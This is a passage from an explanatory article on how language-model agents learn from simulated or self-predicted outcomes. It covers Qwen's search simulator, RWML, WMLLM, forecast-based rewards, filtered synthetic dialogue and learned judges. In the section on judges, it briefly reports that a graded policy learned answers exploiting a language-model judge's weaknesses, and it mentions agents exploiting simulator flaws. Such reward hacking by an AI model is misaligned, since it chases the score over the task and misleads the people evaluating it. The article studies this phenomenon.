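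For web search, the team had the simulator invent worlds, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars. The agent couldn't answer from memory because the facts were new, and it couldn't mistake them for real ones. An agent trained this way scored 50.3 per cent on a test that used the real web, compared with 45.6 per cent for one trained with a live search engine.

The two agents also developed different habits. By design, the simulator's search results left out part of each answer, so its agent learned to open more pages, going from about 2.5 per task to 4. The agent with the live search engine often found enough in the results, and dropped to 1.5 pages per task. The Qwen team wanted the agent to open more pages, but a simulator that left out information by mistake would teach the same habit, and the agent would carry it into the real world.

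### One network that predicts and acts

The Qwen agents practised in a simulation run by a separate network. Three other projects from 2026 come closer to an internal simulator because the agent's own network predicts what its actions will do. In most of them, however, the network learns by comparing its predictions with real results.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), or RWML, first lets an agent act in an environment and records what happens. The network then has to predict each recorded result. If the agent walked to a side table, for example, the network might have to predict that it would see a mug and a tomato. Another network converts the prediction ŝ and the real result s into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the reward is

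r = 1 if the distance between ŝ and s is below a threshold, and 0 otherwise.

This prediction training includes no reward for completing tasks, but it raised success on a set of simulated household tasks from 13.0 to 32.6 per cent. A control that rewarded only the correct format reached 15.1 per cent, so most of the gain came from learning to predict. Adding ordinary reinforcement learning raised success to 87.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 per cent for reinforcement learning alone.

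RWML improves the agent's world model but doesn't train the agent on imagined outcomes. If the network predicts a mug on the table but the table is empty, the empty table determines the reward.

Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, applied a similar idea to designing molecules. Before an evaluator scores a molecule, the network has to predict its properties and overall score. The reward for each step is

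r = (1 − α)s + α(1 − D)

where s is the molecule's actual score, D is the prediction error and α sets how much accuracy counts. With 3,000 evaluations, the best molecules scored 4.07 on average when the agent made no predictions and 4.33 when it had to make them. Neither of those agents had any extra training. Reinforcement learning raised the score only to 4.39, a difference well within the variation between runs. Most of the benefit therefore came from predicting before acting, which is closer to planning than to learning from a simulator.

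Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, went further. Their network has 2 billion parameters and answers questions by searching, or solves mathematics problems. Before each action it writes a short account of what it expects to happen, with a probability q that its plan will succeed. After the attempt, part of the reward for this forecast is

I − (q − I)²

where I is 1 if the final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. The network's actions are rewarded partly for the final result and partly for q itself.

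Suppose two attempts at the same question both fail, but at one step the network gave its plan a 70 per cent chance of success in one attempt and 30 per cent in the other. The final result doesn't favour either action, but the extra term favours the one that followed the 70 per cent forecast, so an imagined success changes the weights. The 70 per cent forecast scores −0.49 and the 30 per cent forecast scores −0.09, which pushes the network to be less confident next time.

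Of the three, this is the clearest case of a network learning from its own imagined outcomes, although real results keep correcting its forecasts. The method scored slightly higher on average than ordinary reinforcement learning, with 50.6 against 49.1 on search questions and 29.5 against 28.4 on mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a network can learn to write forecasts without learning to predict. Teaching the forecast format to a network with ordinary agent training lowered its search score from 38.2 to 37.4. The format raised the score from 39.9 to 41.8 when the network had first trained on records with summaries of what happened next. The difference shrank after reinforcement learning, when even the network with ordinary training did slightly better with the format than without it.

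The table compares the pipelines. The Qwen team also tried using one network for both jobs, so its work appears twice.

| Pipeline | Who supplies the simulator? | Same network as the policy? | Was learning from imagined outcomes the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, using language models | Not specified | Yes, under the name of data synthesis |
| Qwen, separate simulator | The Qwen team, using a specialised model | No, but from the same family | Yes |
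| Qwen, single network | The agent's network, trained on recorded results | Yes | No, the aim was to act better by predicting |
| RWML | The agent's network, trained on recorded results | Yes | No, the aim was to learn a world model |
| *WMLLM* | The agent's network, corrected by an evaluator | Yes | No, the aim was to learn from prediction errors |
| *Internalizing the Future* | The agent's network, trained on summaries of real results | Yes | Yes, in part |

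### When synthetic data becomes practice

None of these projects built its loop by accident, but a team could build one while thinking of it as something else. For example, a company might have its model write both sides of customer-service conversations, keep the ones that end with a satisfied customer, and train the model on them. Its engineers would probably think of this as training on synthetic data.

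Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes conversation x, and let K(x) be 1 if the company keeps it and 0 if not. Training on the kept conversations initially moves the weights, on average, in the direction

Σ p(x) K(x) ∇log p(x) = ∇ Σ p(x) K(x)

The right-hand side is the direction that most increases the chance of an invented conversation passing the filter. The filter therefore acts as a reward, and the company is doing reinforcement learning in an imagined world. Without a filter, K(x) and the sum are always 1, so training on fresh samples of the model's own writing produces no change on average.

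Suppose the model opens half its conversations with an apology and half with an explanation. Of the customers it simulates, 60 per cent are satisfied after an apology and 30 per cent after an explanation. Two thirds of the kept conversations will then begin with an apology, and the model will learn to apologise more often, even if real customers prefer the explanation.

This pipeline meets the definition of learning from an internal simulator because the network contains a model of how customers react, runs it forward turn by turn, and is trained on the results. Nobody wrote a simulator, and the ordinary code that starts the conversations and updates the weights has only instructions to generate, filter and train.

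The problem gets worse if the company trains the model on the customers' lines as well as the agent's. Every customer in the kept conversations is satisfied, so a model that learned them perfectly would simulate satisfied customers whatever the agent said. The next round of filtering would then keep every conversation. The agent in *World Models* had to find flaws in its simulator to exploit, but here the training itself would make the simulator too easy.

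Most synthetic data doesn't come from a model simulating the world. A model that rewrites encyclopedia articles to train its successor isn't simulating the consequences of actions. When a model writes solutions to mathematics problems and a program keeps those that match known answers, the selection depends on facts from outside the model.

### A customer from the same family

Simulated users are already common, and researchers can come to treat them as part of the real environment. RWML was also tested on customer service, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model as the agent and a 235-billion-parameter one as the customer. The method scores the agent's predictions against what happened next, so in this test sentences generated by the larger model counted as real outcomes.

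The agent was learning from simulated experience, but the simulator was external because a different network played the customer. A team that wanted to save money could have the agent's network play both parts. This change might require altering only one setting, and it would make the simulator internal.

Using two models from one family is an intermediate case. They probably share training data and tendencies, so a simulated customer may be easier for the agent to predict than a person, and practice may reinforce mistakes that both models make. It is sensible to also test the agent with a customer simulated by another company's model, as the RWML researchers did with GPT-4.1. This check can't remove the problem, since *The Indispensable Role of User Simulation in the Pursuit of AGI* (2025) argues that simulating users perfectly is probably as hard as building AGI.

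A loop could also form across generations of models. If a company uses each model to simulate users when training its successor, the successor learns behaviour that suits those simulated users, even though no single network learns from its own simulator.

### Judges that imagine a reaction

A learned judge predicts how people would rate an answer. Kimi K2, for example, compares pairs of its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, and the results of these comparisons become its reward in training. Its developer, Moonshot, keeps adjusting the judge using results from tasks that a program can check.

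A judge like this has a small piece of a world model because it predicts how people will respond to something. But a score alone is closer to a value estimate than to a simulation.

A language model acting as a judge simulates the world if it reasons about what would happen next. For example, it might compare two emails that decline an invitation, write that the first would hurt the host and lead them to ask for an explanation, and so prefer the second. Training would then make the second email more likely because of a reaction the judge imagined. If the same network wrote and judged the emails, it would be learning from its own simulator, even though its developers had only asked it to choose the better email.

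This seems the easiest way for a system to start learning from an internal simulator without anyone noticing. None of these papers documents a case, but language models do make such forecasts without special training. The Qwen team found that 69.9 per cent of the explicit predictions in an agent's reasoning were right before it was trained as a world model, and 78.3 per cent were right afterwards. As with written plans, editing a judge's forecasts would show whether they affect its scores.

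Judges also make mistakes unrelated to simulation. When RWML used a language model to grade predictions with partial credit, success on the household tasks fell to 3.6 per cent, worse than with no training. The paper found that the judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses.

### How close ordinary training comes

Published pipelines show how little would have to change for an AI system to start learning from an internal simulator by accident. They can't show how often this happens, because researchers write about this kind of loop when they know they have built one, and a company that had built one unknowingly wouldn't know to report it.

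A setting in the training code can determine whether an agent learns to predict its tools' output. The record of an agent's run alternates between text the agent wrote and text its tools returned. As Wolfe explains in *Agentic World Models*, programmers usually apply a mask that makes training ignore the tools' text. A method called ECHO also trains the network to predict that text, with a weight of about 0.01 to 0.05 relative to the main objective. It needs no additional runs, and it doubled the success rates of Qwen3 models on a difficult set of terminal tasks. A team that fine-tuned a network on complete records and forgot the mask would also train it to predict the tools' text. This would give the network a better world model, but the team would still need to train it on tool replies it had invented before it could learn from its own simulation.

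The same work includes a rare direct measurement of whether agents get better at predicting their environment when they aren't trained to. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with the mask in place, improved the agents' behaviour but hardly improved their predictions of the terminal's output. That is evidence against the idea that training on reward readily builds a better simulator, at least in language models that already know a lot about terminals. But the measurement counts every word of the output, including details that an agent, like MuZero, could ignore and still choose good actions.
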